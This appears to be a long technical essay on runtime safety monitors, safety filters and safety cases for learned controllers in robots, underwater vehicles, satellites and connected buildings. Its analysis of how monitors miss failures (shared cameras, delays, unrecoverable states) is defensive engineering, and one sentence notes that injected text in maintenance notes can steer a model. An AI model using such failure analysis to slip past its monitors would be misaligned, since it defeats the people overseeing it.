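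A filter that prevents more collisions does not always let a robot complete more tasks. Wilkinson and colleagues also tested an older filter that covers only the end of the arm. With it, the robot avoided collisions less often (73.0%) than with their own filter but completed about as many tasks safely (54.4%). On tasks that varied the target object, their own filter cut task completion from 49.5% to 39.0%. Some attempts failed because the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch.

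#### How interventions create unfamiliar states

Task completion fell in Huang and colleagues' experiment because of distribution shift. Their policy had learned from demonstrations in which people moved straight to the target. The filter kept the arm clear of the obstacle by pushing it sideways, but the cameras then showed the scene from positions absent from those demonstrations, so the policy no longer produced useful movements.

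The filter still raised the share of tasks completed safely from zero to 5%, because every attempt without it had involved a collision, including the ones that completed the task. Another model, GR00T N1.5, performed better with the filter on, with a 40% completion rate on both tasks.

Huang and colleagues then replaced many of the direct demonstrations with more varied ones, keeping the total number the same. People followed curved or offset paths with no obstacle in one version, and went around or over an obstacle in another. With the filter on, π0.5 completed 65% to 75% of the sponge attempts and 75% to 90% of the drawer attempts, all without a collision. The obstacle-free version is especially useful for a spacecraft or AUV, because developers can vary a simulated path without predicting every hazard.

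### Does a verified monitor make an unverified model safe?

Hobbs and colleagues state the case for runtime assurance strongly. If the mechanism is assured, meaning that its output is always verifiably safe, then the whole system is safe for all time, whatever the main controller does. For a machine with a backup controller, the argument has four premises:

1. People have written down which states are unsafe.
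2. The monitor has the machine's true state.
3. The switch to the backup happens in time.
4. The backup can recover from the state in which it takes over.
5. So the machine never enters an unsafe state, however bad the model's commands are.

The conclusion follows from the four premises. A team can also upload a new network without verifying the monitor again. But it is hard to make them all true of a real machine.

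#### Writing down the unsafe states

A rule such as "stay at least 30 metres from the other aircraft" is easy to write as a formula. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, point out that many dangers are hard to express this way, such as spilling a liquid, toppling one object with another or making a stack unstable. A distance rule also can't protect something the robot has to touch. Wilkinson and colleagues remove the target from the map of obstacles so that the arm can pick it up.

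Semantic hazards, such as a hand where a mug should be, are harder still to handle. Tabbara and colleagues trained a filter that takes its safety rule as a written sentence. It reduced violations but transferred only partly to rules it wasn't trained on. Such a filter is itself a learned model, so using it gives up the verified monitor that the argument depends on.

Formal proofs tend to cover the properties that are easiest to state. Gross, Clark and colleagues (2016) proved in *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control* that a satellite's control system would never violate a set of rules about its actuators' limits. This proof is useful, but it does not rule out other errors, such as pointing a telescope at the Sun.

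#### Knowing the state

Safety guarantees assume that the controller's model and perception match reality closely enough. If an autonomous underwater vehicle hits a wall when it has calculated four metres of margin, only this assumption has failed, since its formula is correct and its brakes work. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees become invalid when the real system departs significantly from the model, and Wilkinson and colleagues make theirs conditional on a perception system that never underestimates the size of an obstacle.

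Engineers can subtract a margin for error. If the sonar may be wrong by up to $e$, a safer function is

$$h = d - e - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

An error of up to two metres reduces the AUV's margin from 8.75 metres to 6.75, which is a small loss. To cover an error of ten metres, the vehicle would have to stay at least 21 metres from the wall at 1.5 metres a second, and at least 10 metres away at any speed, so it could never inspect the wall. A margin also helps only if somebody knows how large the error can be, and the error of a sonar that keeps repeating an old reading has no upper limit while the vehicle moves.

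#### Switching in time

If the AUV's thrusters take two seconds to reverse, it travels another three metres before braking begins, and $h$ has to include that distance. Delay also matters for InnoCube, whose control loop runs once a second. At the permitted wheel torque, the satellite's roll rate can rise by about 3.5 degrees a second in that time, so if the cage also checks once a second, it may act at 23 degrees a second instead of 20. This overshoot is harmless for InnoCube, but a similar one could destroy a lander.

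The model must also be unable to delay the monitor. Sha lists this kind of protection and timeliness among the properties engineers have to verify. In Agarwal's system, one call to the policy takes 177 milliseconds and a filter step takes about 2, so the two run on different processors. If the filter had to wait for the policy, it would often act too late.

Acting earlier leads to more false alarms. A monitor that checks once a second makes 86,400 checks in a 24-hour dive. If one check in 100,000 produces a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one unnecessary intervention is 58%. Requiring three bad readings in a row would eliminate nearly all false alarms, but it would add two seconds of delay, or another three metres of travel. A false alarm on InnoCube loses one experiment, whereas an unnecessary abort that sends an AUV upwards under an ice shelf could lose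 the vehicle.

#### Recovering from there

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* notes that any safe switching rule is limited by how well engineers can describe the region from which the backup can recover. That region can also shrink during a mission. If a failed thruster halves the AUV's braking to 0.05 metres per second squared, its stopping distance doubles to 22.5 metres. At 20 metres from the wall, $h$ is then −2.5 metres, so the backup can no longer prevent a collision.

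Recovery can require more than braking. For an AUV under ice, the monitor should compare the remaining battery energy with the energy needed to reach open water. Suppose the vehicle has 5 kilowatt-hours left, is 20 kilometres from open water, and uses 0.15 kilowatt-hours per kilometre. It needs 3 kilowatt-hours to get out, which leaves 2 for exploring and for errors in the estimate. Turning back at a fixed battery level would not provide the same protection, because it ignores the distance to open water.

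The safety argument therefore relies less on the network and more on the written limits, the sensors, the timing and the backup. This is still a gain because engineers can measure a sonar's error or a thruster's delay far more easily than they can predict a network's output. But Hobbs and colleagues are right that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller, because the machine depends on that controller whenever the monitor fails.

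### Two safeguards with one camera

Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in 1 of 100 situations and its monitor misses a danger in 1 of 100. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that both fail together in 1 of 10,000. The correct formula is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{monitor fails} \mid \text{model fails})$$

The last term is the chance that the monitor fails when the model has failed. It equals 1 in 100 only if the two failures are independent.

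A shared camera can easily make them dependent. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* gives the example of a pallet that blocks the view. If the model and the safety layer both use that view, the safety layer may simply confirm the model's mistake. Let $c$ be the chance of a camera problem that defeats both, and let $p$ be the total chance that each one fails. If their other failures are independent,

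$$P(\text{both fail}) = c + \frac{(p - c)^2}{1 - c}$$

| Share of each safeguard's failures that the camera causes | Chance that both fail, if each fails 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 900 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

If the camera causes only a tenth of the failures, the combination is about 11 times as likely to fail as the simple multiplication suggests, and if it causes all of them, the monitor does not make the system any safer.

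Safety filters and backup controllers often share sensors with the controllers they check. In Agarwal's tests on a real arm, the policy and the filter used the same external camera, although the policy also had a wrist camera. InnoCube's cage has a similar weakness because, although it receives the satellite's raw sensor data, it gets the rotation rate from the same gyroscope as the controller. In Agarwal's system, the vision-language model that identifies the hazard can also make errors that a second camera wouldn't fix. In six of 624 simulated attempts, it gave the same plausible but incorrect name, and the filter protected the wrong object.

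Wilkinson and colleagues used two lidars and two stereo cameras on their real arm, so an obstacle hidden from one sensor might still be visible to another. An AUV can compare its sonar with a pressure sensor, which gives its depth without using sound. Subtracting that depth from the charted depth of the seabed gives a rough height above the bottom. The chart may be wrong by several metres, but it won't be wrong for the same reason as the sonar. Stanford Law School suggests restricting the workspace with a physical barrier, which is even more independent because it requires no sensing.

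Teams can also measure how often the monitor misses the model's failures. Showing that joint failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 representative trials without a joint failure. It is much easier to collect 100 situations in which the model fails, including some with a blocked or frozen camera, and count how many the monitor misses. If the model fails 1 time in 100 and the monitor misses 30 of the 100 collected failures, the chance of a joint failure is closer to 3 in 1,000 than to 1 in 10,000.

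### Training for safety and limits from outside

Developers can also try to make the model itself safe, so that a monitor seldom has to act. Training can cover dangers that nobody knows how to write as a formula, as refusal training did in the HazardArena tests. A model that has learned to avoid an obstacle also doesn't get pushed into unfamiliar states.

But training becomes less dependable as conditions move away from the demonstrations. When Huang and colleagues switched off the filter on the two versions of π0.5 trained on varied demonstrations, 80% and 65% of attempts at the sponge task avoided collisions if the obstacles were familiar, and 50% and 35% did if they were unfamiliar. With the filter on, every attempt avoided collisions. Written instructions are not dependable either, since Tabbara and colleagues found that explicit safety constraints in the prompt can have little effect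 on a vision-language-action model's movements.

Limits outside the learned controller are also easier to change. InnoCube's operators could adjust the cage with a command from the ground, whereas the learned controller needed further training. That training added a penalty on fast rotation that began at half the cage's limit, which made an ordinary turn less likely to trigger a shutdown.

It therefore makes sense to put an outside limit on every danger that sensors can measure, and to use training to address the dangers they can't measure and to keep the model away from the limits. The case for doing both is stronger in space and the deep sea than in a laboratory. When a filter kept Huang and colleagues' arm clear of an obstacle but the arm never finished its task, somebody could reset it and try again. An AUV whose policy can't find a way around a ridge of ice can also avoid a collision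 by hovering in front of it, but it won't return if its battery runs out there. A team planning such a mission should train and test the policy with the filter active, and count a failure to return as a safety failure.

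## Learned control spread over connected devices

An AUV's monitor is in the same hull as the thrusters it overrides, so its commands travel only a metre or two along a wire. In a connected control system, a network joins sensors, models and actuators that are in different places. In an office building, for example, temperature sensors in 40 rooms may send readings to a computer in the basement. A model on a distant server then calculates new targets, and motors on the roof open or close the air vents.

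A robot controlled entirely on board is not a connected control system, even if it sends photographs to its owner. Neither is a set of devices that only report data. If a rain gauge reports ten times the actual rainfall, it spoils a weather record, but nothing moves as a result. If an engineer later links the gauge to a program that opens a reservoir's gates, the same error could cause the program to open them and flood a village.

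### One command, from sensor to valve

Suppose a motorised valve controls the flow of hot water to a school's radiators. One cycle of control might go like this:

1. A sensor in a classroom measures 17 °C and sends the reading along with the time.
2. A local computer in the boiler room, which engineers call an edge computer, collects the readings from every classroom, discards impossible ones and sends the rest to a server.
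3. A learned model on the server combines the readings with a weather forecast and outputs a target, such as "valve 60% open".
4. The local computer checks the target against fixed limits and passes it on.
5. The valve's own controller runs the motor until the valve is 60% open, then reports its position.

In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando recommends a similar division for robots. The server does the long-range planning, the edge computer approves, changes or rejects each proposal, and the robot's own controller keeps the final authority to stop. Each proposal has an expiry time, such as 500 milliseconds, and a fallback in case a check fails. Ando offers no experiment to support the design, but expiry times and fallbacks address problems that occur in any network.

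A device should ignore a command that arrives after its expiry time, because the model chose it for conditions that may have passed. An expiry time of half a second suits a moving robot, while a radiator valve could accept commands that are 15 minutes old. The check works only if the sender's clock and the device's clock agree.

Commands can also arrive twice. A sender that receives no acknowledgement usually repeats the message, even if the command arrived and only the acknowledgement was lost. A valve that receives "open by another 10%" twice opens by 20%, whereas repeating "open to 60%" does no harm. Commands should therefore state a position and carry a serial number, so that the valve can ignore repeats.

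Engineers need to choose in advance what a valve does when no command arrives, and the safe choice depends on what the valve is for. An irrigation valve should usually close, because an open one can drain a tank overnight. A valve that supplies cooling water to a furnace should open. The school's valve could switch to control by an ordinary thermostat.

### Four hazards of connection

#### Losing the link

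In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested a learned heating controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. The controller sent a new temperature setting to the thermostat once an hour through an online service. Failures in outside services or in the measurement system interrupted the controller five times, for about seven days in total.

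The heat pump had its own controls, so it did not need the learned controller to keep the house warm. A house also cools slowly. In the thermal model that the team fitted for its conventional controller, warming the house by one degree takes 6.5 kilowatt-hours, and the house loses one kilowatt for every 2.04 degrees of difference from the outdoors. At 20 °C inside and −10 °C outside, with the heating off, it would at first cool by

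$$\frac{20 - (-10)}{2.04 \times 6.5} \approx 2.3 \text{ degrees an hour}$$

A ten-minute failure would therefore cause a change of at most 0.4 degrees. An AUV moving at two metres a second would travel 1.2 kilometres in that time.

Connection failures can also corrupt what a controller learns. If the network drops a command but the log records it as carried out, a controller that learns from live data will associate the next temperature with an action that never happened. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data for training.

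#### Old and conflicting readings

If a sensor's error is at most $e_0$ and the quantity it measures changes by at most $r$ per second, a reading that is $a$ seconds old can be wrong by up to $e_0 + ra$. If an AUV's sonar gets stuck on one reading, $a$ keeps growing, and so does the possible error in the vehicle's height.

Two working sensors can also disagree. In the Indiana house, the learned controller used a temperature sensor in an air duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. The thermostat often turned the heating off once the air around its sensor was warm enough, so the house used less energy than the controller had planned. This distorted the data the controller was learning from. Its estimate of how much the sun warms the house eventually became negative, as if sunshine cooled the rooms. Mulayim and colleagues give the mismatch between planned and actual heating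 as one of two likely reasons the learned values drifted.

#### Devices that work against one another

Suppose an engineer tunes an air-conditioning unit to remove 80% of the temperature error every five minutes. It works well alone, so the owner installs three of them in one hall. If each of $n$ units removes a fraction $k$ of the error $e_t$ without allowing for the others, the next error is

$$e_{t+1} = (1 - nk)\,e_t$$

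With one unit, an error of 1 degree shrinks to 0.2 degrees. With two, it becomes −0.6 degrees, then swings between warm and cold by smaller amounts until it dies away. With three, the swings grow. A hall that is 1 degree too warm becomes 1.4 degrees too cold, then 2 degrees too warm, then 2.7 degrees too cold, and so on until the units reach their power limits. Each unit behaves as designed, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

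People can look up $k$ in a hand-written controller and reduce it, but a learned policy has no such number to look up, and its response may change after retraining. The owner would therefore have to test the units together or have one controller coordinate them.

#### One update for every device

In January 2016, a software bug drained the batteries of many Nest thermostats and left some homes without heating. Nest traced the bug to a December update. Unlike a bad installation, which affects one house, a bad update can affect every house that receives it.

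Suppose 1,000 buildings each run a copy of the same model, and each copy has a 1% chance of failing this month. If the failures are independent, about ten copies will fail, which a repair team can manage. If the only cause of failure is a shared update, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail at once. The average is ten in both cases, but no repair team could handle 1,000 failures at once.

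Companies can limit this risk by updating a few devices first. If an update breaks 1 building in 100, a trial in 300 buildings has a 95% chance of revealing the fault. But the trial has to last long enough and cover the right conditions. A one-week trial in December might have missed the thermostat bug, and a summer trial would barely test the heating.

A satellite or an AUV needs a further precaution, because a bad update may disable the radio needed to receive a fix. The vehicle can keep its old software and switch back to it automatically if the new version fails to make contact within a set time.

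### A building with one faulty smoke reading

Suppose on a January morning, dust from drilling gets into a smoke detector on the third floor of an office building. Dust scatters light much like smoke, so the detector reports smoke. The supply fans stop to avoid spreading smoke, and the door locks release so people can leave.

The learned heating controller is not connected to the fire alarm. With the fans off, less warm air reaches the third floor, so the temperature there falls and the controller raises the boiler's target temperature. The floor will overheat when the fans restart.

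The fans also cool a small server room. If the computers there give off 20 kilowatts and the room holds 150 cubic metres of air, the air would warm by ten degrees in 90 seconds without the fans if the walls and equipment absorbed no heat. They do absorb some, which slows the warming, but the computers may still shut down before anyone finds the dusty detector. If one of those computers manages the door locks, the security staff can no longer lock the doors remotely. If the message that clears the alarm then gets lost, the doors may stay unlocked all weekend.

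Requiring two detectors to agree before anything happens would prevent most of this, but it could also delay the response to a real fire. Suppose the building has two false alarms a year and one real fire in a hundred years. The chance $p$ that an alarm is real is then about 1 in 200. Acting on a single reading is worthwhile if

$$p \, C_{\text{miss}} > (1 - p) \, C_{\text{false}}$$

where $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of not responding to a real fire and $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of responding to a false one. The response is therefore worthwhile if missing a fire would be at least 200 times as bad as a false alarm. Escape doors easily meet this test, because the alternatives are trapped people and an hour of weaker security. Cutting off the server room's cooling may not, so it could have a separate cooler that recirculates the room's own air and stops only when a detector in that room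 reports smoke.

The fire alarm should release the doors over dedicated wiring, without involving the server or the learned model, and people should be able to open the doors by hand from inside. The heating controller should also receive the alarm, hold its output steady, and exclude the episode from its training data. In practice, fire codes determine many of these responses, so designers have to make learned control compatible with them.

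### Learned control in working buildings and plants

Google's work on data centres made learned cooling famous. Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) reported in *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* that a controller could safely regulate a server floor after only a few hours of learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's cooling system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because its controller may be better described as predictive control. Several other organisations have since put learned controllers into working buildings and plants.

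#### Models that set targets

The survey's preferred example is a 2022 experiment on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. The learned controller recommended targets, such as temperatures, for the existing controllers to track, and returned control to the building's ordinary procedure if no available action was safe. This is close to the Simplex design, with the old system as the backup.

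Meta has used learned models since 2021 to adjust the airflow into its data centres. Its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports average savings of 20% in fan energy and 4% in water at one pilot region. The company trained the model in a physics-based simulator because a bad decision in a live data centre could disrupt its services. Meta has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres, according to its *Closed loop cooling explained* (2026).

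#### Models that control equipment directly

At a chemical plant owned by ENEOS Materials in Japan, a learned model operates two valves on a distillation column. The developers built a simulator from plant data, trained the model in it and had engineers check the model's actions (Control Global, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*). At first, operators typed the model's values into the control system (Yokogawa, *"A world's first" is now routine*). The model then controlled the column for almost a year before ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023).

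Yokogawa, which supplied the model, has also installed several coordinated learned controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they directly control the removal of acid gases (Yokogawa, 2025). Industry EMEA's *Aramco and Yokogawa Commission Autonomous AI Control Agents* reports that use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) fell by 10–15% and electricity use by 5%.

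*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports the best published safety result. Its controller ran air-cooling units in a large working data centre and, in 2,000 hours of experiments, saved 14–21% of cooling energy without breaking a safety limit. However, 2,000 hours is less than three months of continuous running.

#### How far to trust the savings

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may not predict savings at another site. In the Indiana house, for example, the learned controller used 20.9% less energy than the ordinary thermostat after correction for the weather, but part of that saving came from keeping the house colder, at an average of 18.3 °C instead of 19.9 °C. After correction for the colder rooms, the saving was 8.0%, compared with 11.3% for model predictive control,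 though the difference between the two controllers could be due to chance. The occupants reported discomfort three times under learned control. A fixed rule stopped both controllers from setting the temperature below 17 °C, which prevented the learned controller from making the house dangerously cold.

Most research on learned building control never reaches a real building. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which 11% of studies had done so. Formal guarantees also come mostly from simulation. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), one policy cut energy use by 27.6%, but the safety certificate covers a different policy, whose main benefit was comfort.

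### Seabed sensors and underwater vehicles

For devices on land, engineers can choose where to run a model, but underwater the low bandwidth of acoustic links often forces them to run it on the device. A hydrophone (an underwater microphone) that takes 96,000 samples a second at 24 bits each produces 2.3 megabits a second. A modem running at 10 kilobits a second could send less than half a percent of that, and neighbouring sensors have to share the channel. If the sensor runs a model that detects whale calls, it can instead send 200 bits for each call, giving its time, direction and type, which takes a fiftieth of a second.

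The US tsunami warning system DART has for decades used hand-written rules to decide which data to send. Each pressure sensor on the seabed compares its readings with a prediction of the tide. It normally sends only occasional summaries to a buoy, which relays them by satellite. If the water level differs from the prediction by about three centimetres, the sensor sends detailed readings at once. A learned detector could save bandwidth in the same way, but people on shore could not check what it had discarded. The sensor should therefore store at least some raw recordings for a ship to collect.

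Conflicting readings are a particular problem underwater because satellite time signals don't reach the seabed, so clocks there can't be corrected by satellite. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) can measure its distance from a beacon by timing a sound pulse from it, but their clocks must agree. If one clock gains one part in a million, it is 86 milliseconds ahead after a day, which makes the distance wrong by about 130 metres. If the AUV instead sends a pulse and times the beacon's reply, it needs only its own clock, but each measurement takes up more of the shared acoustic channel.

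Updates are slow too. A 100-megabyte model would take 22 hours to send at 10 kilobits a second, even without errors, so most updates wait until a ship recovers the device. One bad update is therefore unlikely to disable a whole network overnight, but neighbouring sensors may run different versions. An AUV that combines their reports needs a record of which version produced each one.

A cable removes most of these limits. Cabled observatories, such as NEPTUNE off Canada's west coast, send power to seabed instruments and carry their data to shore through optical fibre, so a server on land can do the computing. An AUV that leaves a cabled dock must again rely on its own computer.

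### Security

Text or data that a device reads can influence its actions. A model that reads maintenance notes may treat a sentence in a note as an instruction, whoever wrote it. A false temperature reading can also change a valve's position. Developers can train models to resist such inputs, but a plant's safety shouldn't depend on the training working every time.

Several protections work regardless of what the model outputs. If valves and locks are on a separate network, an intruder in the office's email system has no direct route to them. Least authority means giving each program only the permissions its task requires, so a model that adjusts heating should have no access to door locks. Local manual controls, such as a handle on a valve, still work if someone has taken over the network.

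Updates should carry a digital signature, which lets a device check who issued the software and whether anyone has altered it. A signature doesn't show that the software works properly, and the manufacturer itself can introduce faults, as Nest did with the bug that drained its thermostats' batteries.

#### Guidance from CISA and its partners

On 3 December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out four principles for operators of critical infrastructure:

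1. Understand AI's particular risks, and train staff to check its outputs.
2. Use AI only where it suits the job better than established technology.
3. Assign responsibility for it, and test it outside the working plant first.
4. Monitor it, and be able to run the plant without it.

CISA advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. It also recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, which requires staff who still know how to run the plant by hand.

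CISA prefers designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system permanent access to that network. This suits a model that predicts when a pump will need repair, but a remote model that controls a valve has to send commands back in. A plant that follows the advice strictly would have to run such a model on site or have a person enter its outputs, as the ENEOS operators did at first.

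The guidance is voluntary and does not ban direct control like that at Fadhili. Requiring approval of every action would defeat the purpose of a controller that adjusts valves continuously. Such plants can make more use of the advice to set thresholds at which control returns to the conventional system.

#### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, is binding. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU as "products with digital elements", along with their remote data processing, as Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes. A connected thermostat and the manufacturer's server that controls it can therefore come under the same rules. The act applies in stages:

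| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers' duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties, including secure design and updates |

The reporting duty is now in force. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the reporting website the day the duty took effect. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For a severe incident, it is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

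From December 2027, products will have to protect commands against unauthorised changes, keep their basic functions available after an incident, and limit disruption to other devices. Manufacturers will have to distribute security updates securely and, where feasible, separately from updates that change how the product works. Separate updates let the owner of a device controlled by a learned model fix a security hole without also accepting a new model. The act, as reproduced by Prighter, requires at least five years of support, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

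The act leaves a gap for learned control because most of its duties won't apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them. The reporting duty already covers these products. Boilers and air-conditioning systems can last 15 years or more, so many older devices will stay in use.

The other gap is that the reporting duty covers only security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines a severe incident by its effect on the product's security. If a learned controller overheats a school through its own error, the manufacturer probably doesn't have to report it under this act. The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI built into products covered by EU product-safety laws, but those duties now start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

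### Computing on board or on a server

A server can run a larger model than a thermostat can, and it can combine readings from many devices. It could detect that three air-conditioning units are overcorrecting, while each unit alone would detect only a swinging temperature. The manufacturer can also repair one server faster than 10,000 devices. However, control from a server adds delay, depends on a network link and allows one error to affect more devices.

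A device that runs its learned model on board keeps working when its connection fails and gives an intruder fewer ways in. But it has less information and a smaller model, and some devices will miss updates.

The choice depends largely on how long the machine can safely go without a new command. With no heating on a −10 °C day, the Indiana house would cool from 20 °C to 5 °C in about nine hours, ignoring the heat stored in its walls. The learned controller's interruptions lasted about a day and a half on average, so even a house shouldn't depend entirely on a server. It can safely take its temperature targets from a server if a local thermostat keeps the temperature above a fixed minimum.

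The same division works for an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), but with much more of the control on board. A ship can send a new survey area by sound, while the vehicle itself has to avoid obstacles, monitor its battery and decide when to abort. Developers can test the division by cutting the link at the worst moment they can think of during a trial and recording what every actuator does until the link returns.

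## Evidence that a learned controller is safe enough to deploy

Cutting a machine's network link in a trial shows how that machine responds on one day. Before sending a learned controller to sea or into orbit, a team also needs to know how often the controller will fail during the mission, and how confident the team can be in that failure rate.

### Verification, validation and the safety case

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification is right for the job. Suppose a specification requires an AUV to stay at least three metres above the charted seabed. The team verifies the vehicle by showing that it never goes lower in tests. If the survey area contains a wreck with a four-metre mast, the vehicle can meet its specification and still hit the mast, and more tests against the same specification would not reveal the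 mistake.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers divide that claim into smaller ones until they can support each with a test, a calculation or an inspection. *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* (Barker, Groom and Hussain, 2025) describes safety cases as the basic way to demonstrate safety in the nuclear, defence and aerospace industries.

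Not everyone uses these words the same way. In its 2026 standard for AUVs, ISO defines validation as checking data for correctness or compliance, which would not catch the mast. It defines a safety case as a "structured argument backed by evidence" but does not say what the argument has to establish.

A safety case can also miss the most important hazard. In 2006, a fire brought down a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. People who argue for a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it, so a good safety case states what result would prove it wrong.

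### What a code reviewer can check

Line-by-line review works if a reader can work out what each line does and trace its purpose to a requirement. A line that commands a climb when the vehicle is below three metres meets both conditions. Reviewers also expect the tests to run every branch of the program.

Suppose a network takes in 39 numbers, as the satellite controller LeLaR does, passes them through two layers of 64 units each, and outputs three commands. Training sets its 6,915 parameters. The program that runs the network is short because it only multiplies, adds and compares, and a single test input can run every line. But the controller's behaviour depends on the parameters. None of them corresponds to a requirement, and nearly all of them affect all three commands.

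In a common neural network design, each unit passes on a positive result and outputs zero otherwise. A network with 128 units has up to $2^{128}$ combinations of active and inactive units, and each combination gives a different formula for the commands. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) concludes that for many complex models "inspection of code does not make sense". Testers can instead count how many units the test inputs activate, but a few inputs could activate every unit and leave almost all the combinations untested.

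Barker and colleagues list non-deterministic behaviour among the reasons that older safety standards don't suit machine learning. Non-determinism is a lesser problem for a controller that has stopped learning. In *Feasibility of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pérez-Muñoz, López-García and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a simulated satellite and ran it on an embedded computer. They point out that a network with frozen weights always gives the same output for the same input, within a bounded time. Engineers can therefore check its timing and memory use with ordinary methods, but they still can't tell from one output what the network will do when the input changes slightly.

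Radiation can also change a model's weights after all checks are complete. If a particle flips the top bit of the exponent in a weight of 0.5, stored as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, the weight becomes about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. ECSS suggests deliberately flipping bits in tests and having several copies of a model vote on the output.

### How many trials it takes

If a controller fails with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

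$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% after 300 trials without a failure, but showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the team would then need about 470 trials in total to show a rate below 1%.

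The same calculation puts some of the experiments in earlier sections into perspective:

| Experiment | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| LeLaR's flight-agent, turns in orbit | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| CORL-AUV with extra weight, waypoints in a tank | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Girona AUV, docking in a tank | 2 of 10 | 51% |
| HazardArena's retrained arm, unsafe tasks | 2 of 500 | 1.3% |

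Even these bounds may be too low, because they assume independent trials. The 15 waypoints came from five runs of one policy. If a run tends to succeed or fail as a whole, there were effectively only five trials, and the bound rises to 45%.

The trials must also resemble actual use, and somebody has to notice every failure. The controller must stay the same throughout, because retraining produces a new controller with no test record. Evidence also looks much stronger than it is when a team tests many controllers and reports only one that passed. Suppose a team trains 20 controllers that each fail 1% of the time, and tests each one in 300 trials. Each controller has only a 5% chance of passing without a failure, but there is a 63% chance that at least one passes.

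Showing a low failure rate by operating the real machine quickly becomes impractical as the rate falls. To show that an AUV fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 day-long dives, a single vehicle would have to dive continuously for 82 years without a failure. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives one failure per billion flight hours as a threshold for aircraft. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years to show that it meets this threshold.

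#### Missions that fly once

One successful mission puts an upper bound of 95% on the chance of failure, which is almost no information, and a team preparing for its first landing has no successful landing to count. The team can instead divide the mission into events that it can repeat. Suppose a probe has to make 200 turns and the team accepts a 1% chance that at least one of them ends the mission. The chance of failure per turn can then be at most about 1 in 20,000, and showing this takes 60,000 turns without a failure.

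Expert judgement can make up for some of the missing evidence, as it did for Autosub3, but the experts in that case sometimes disagreed widely about the same fault. For a mission that flies once, statistics from the real machine can usually rule out a bad controller but can't show that a good one is good enough.

#### What simulation adds

A computer can simulate 60,000 turns in hours. Suppose a share $g$ of real situations involves something the simulator does not reproduce, such as a reaction wheel that starts 20 seconds late. The real failure rate is then

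$$p_{\text{real}} = (1-g)\,p_{\text{sim}} + g\,p_{\text{out}}$$

where $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the failure rate in situations the simulator reproduces and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the rate in all the others. If $g$ is 1 in 200, the real failure rate could be as high as 0.5% even after a million perfect simulated runs. The team can show that $g$ is below 1 in 200 only by comparing the simulator with about 600 real situations and finding no important difference. Simulation therefore reduces the number of real trials that a team needs, but not to zero.

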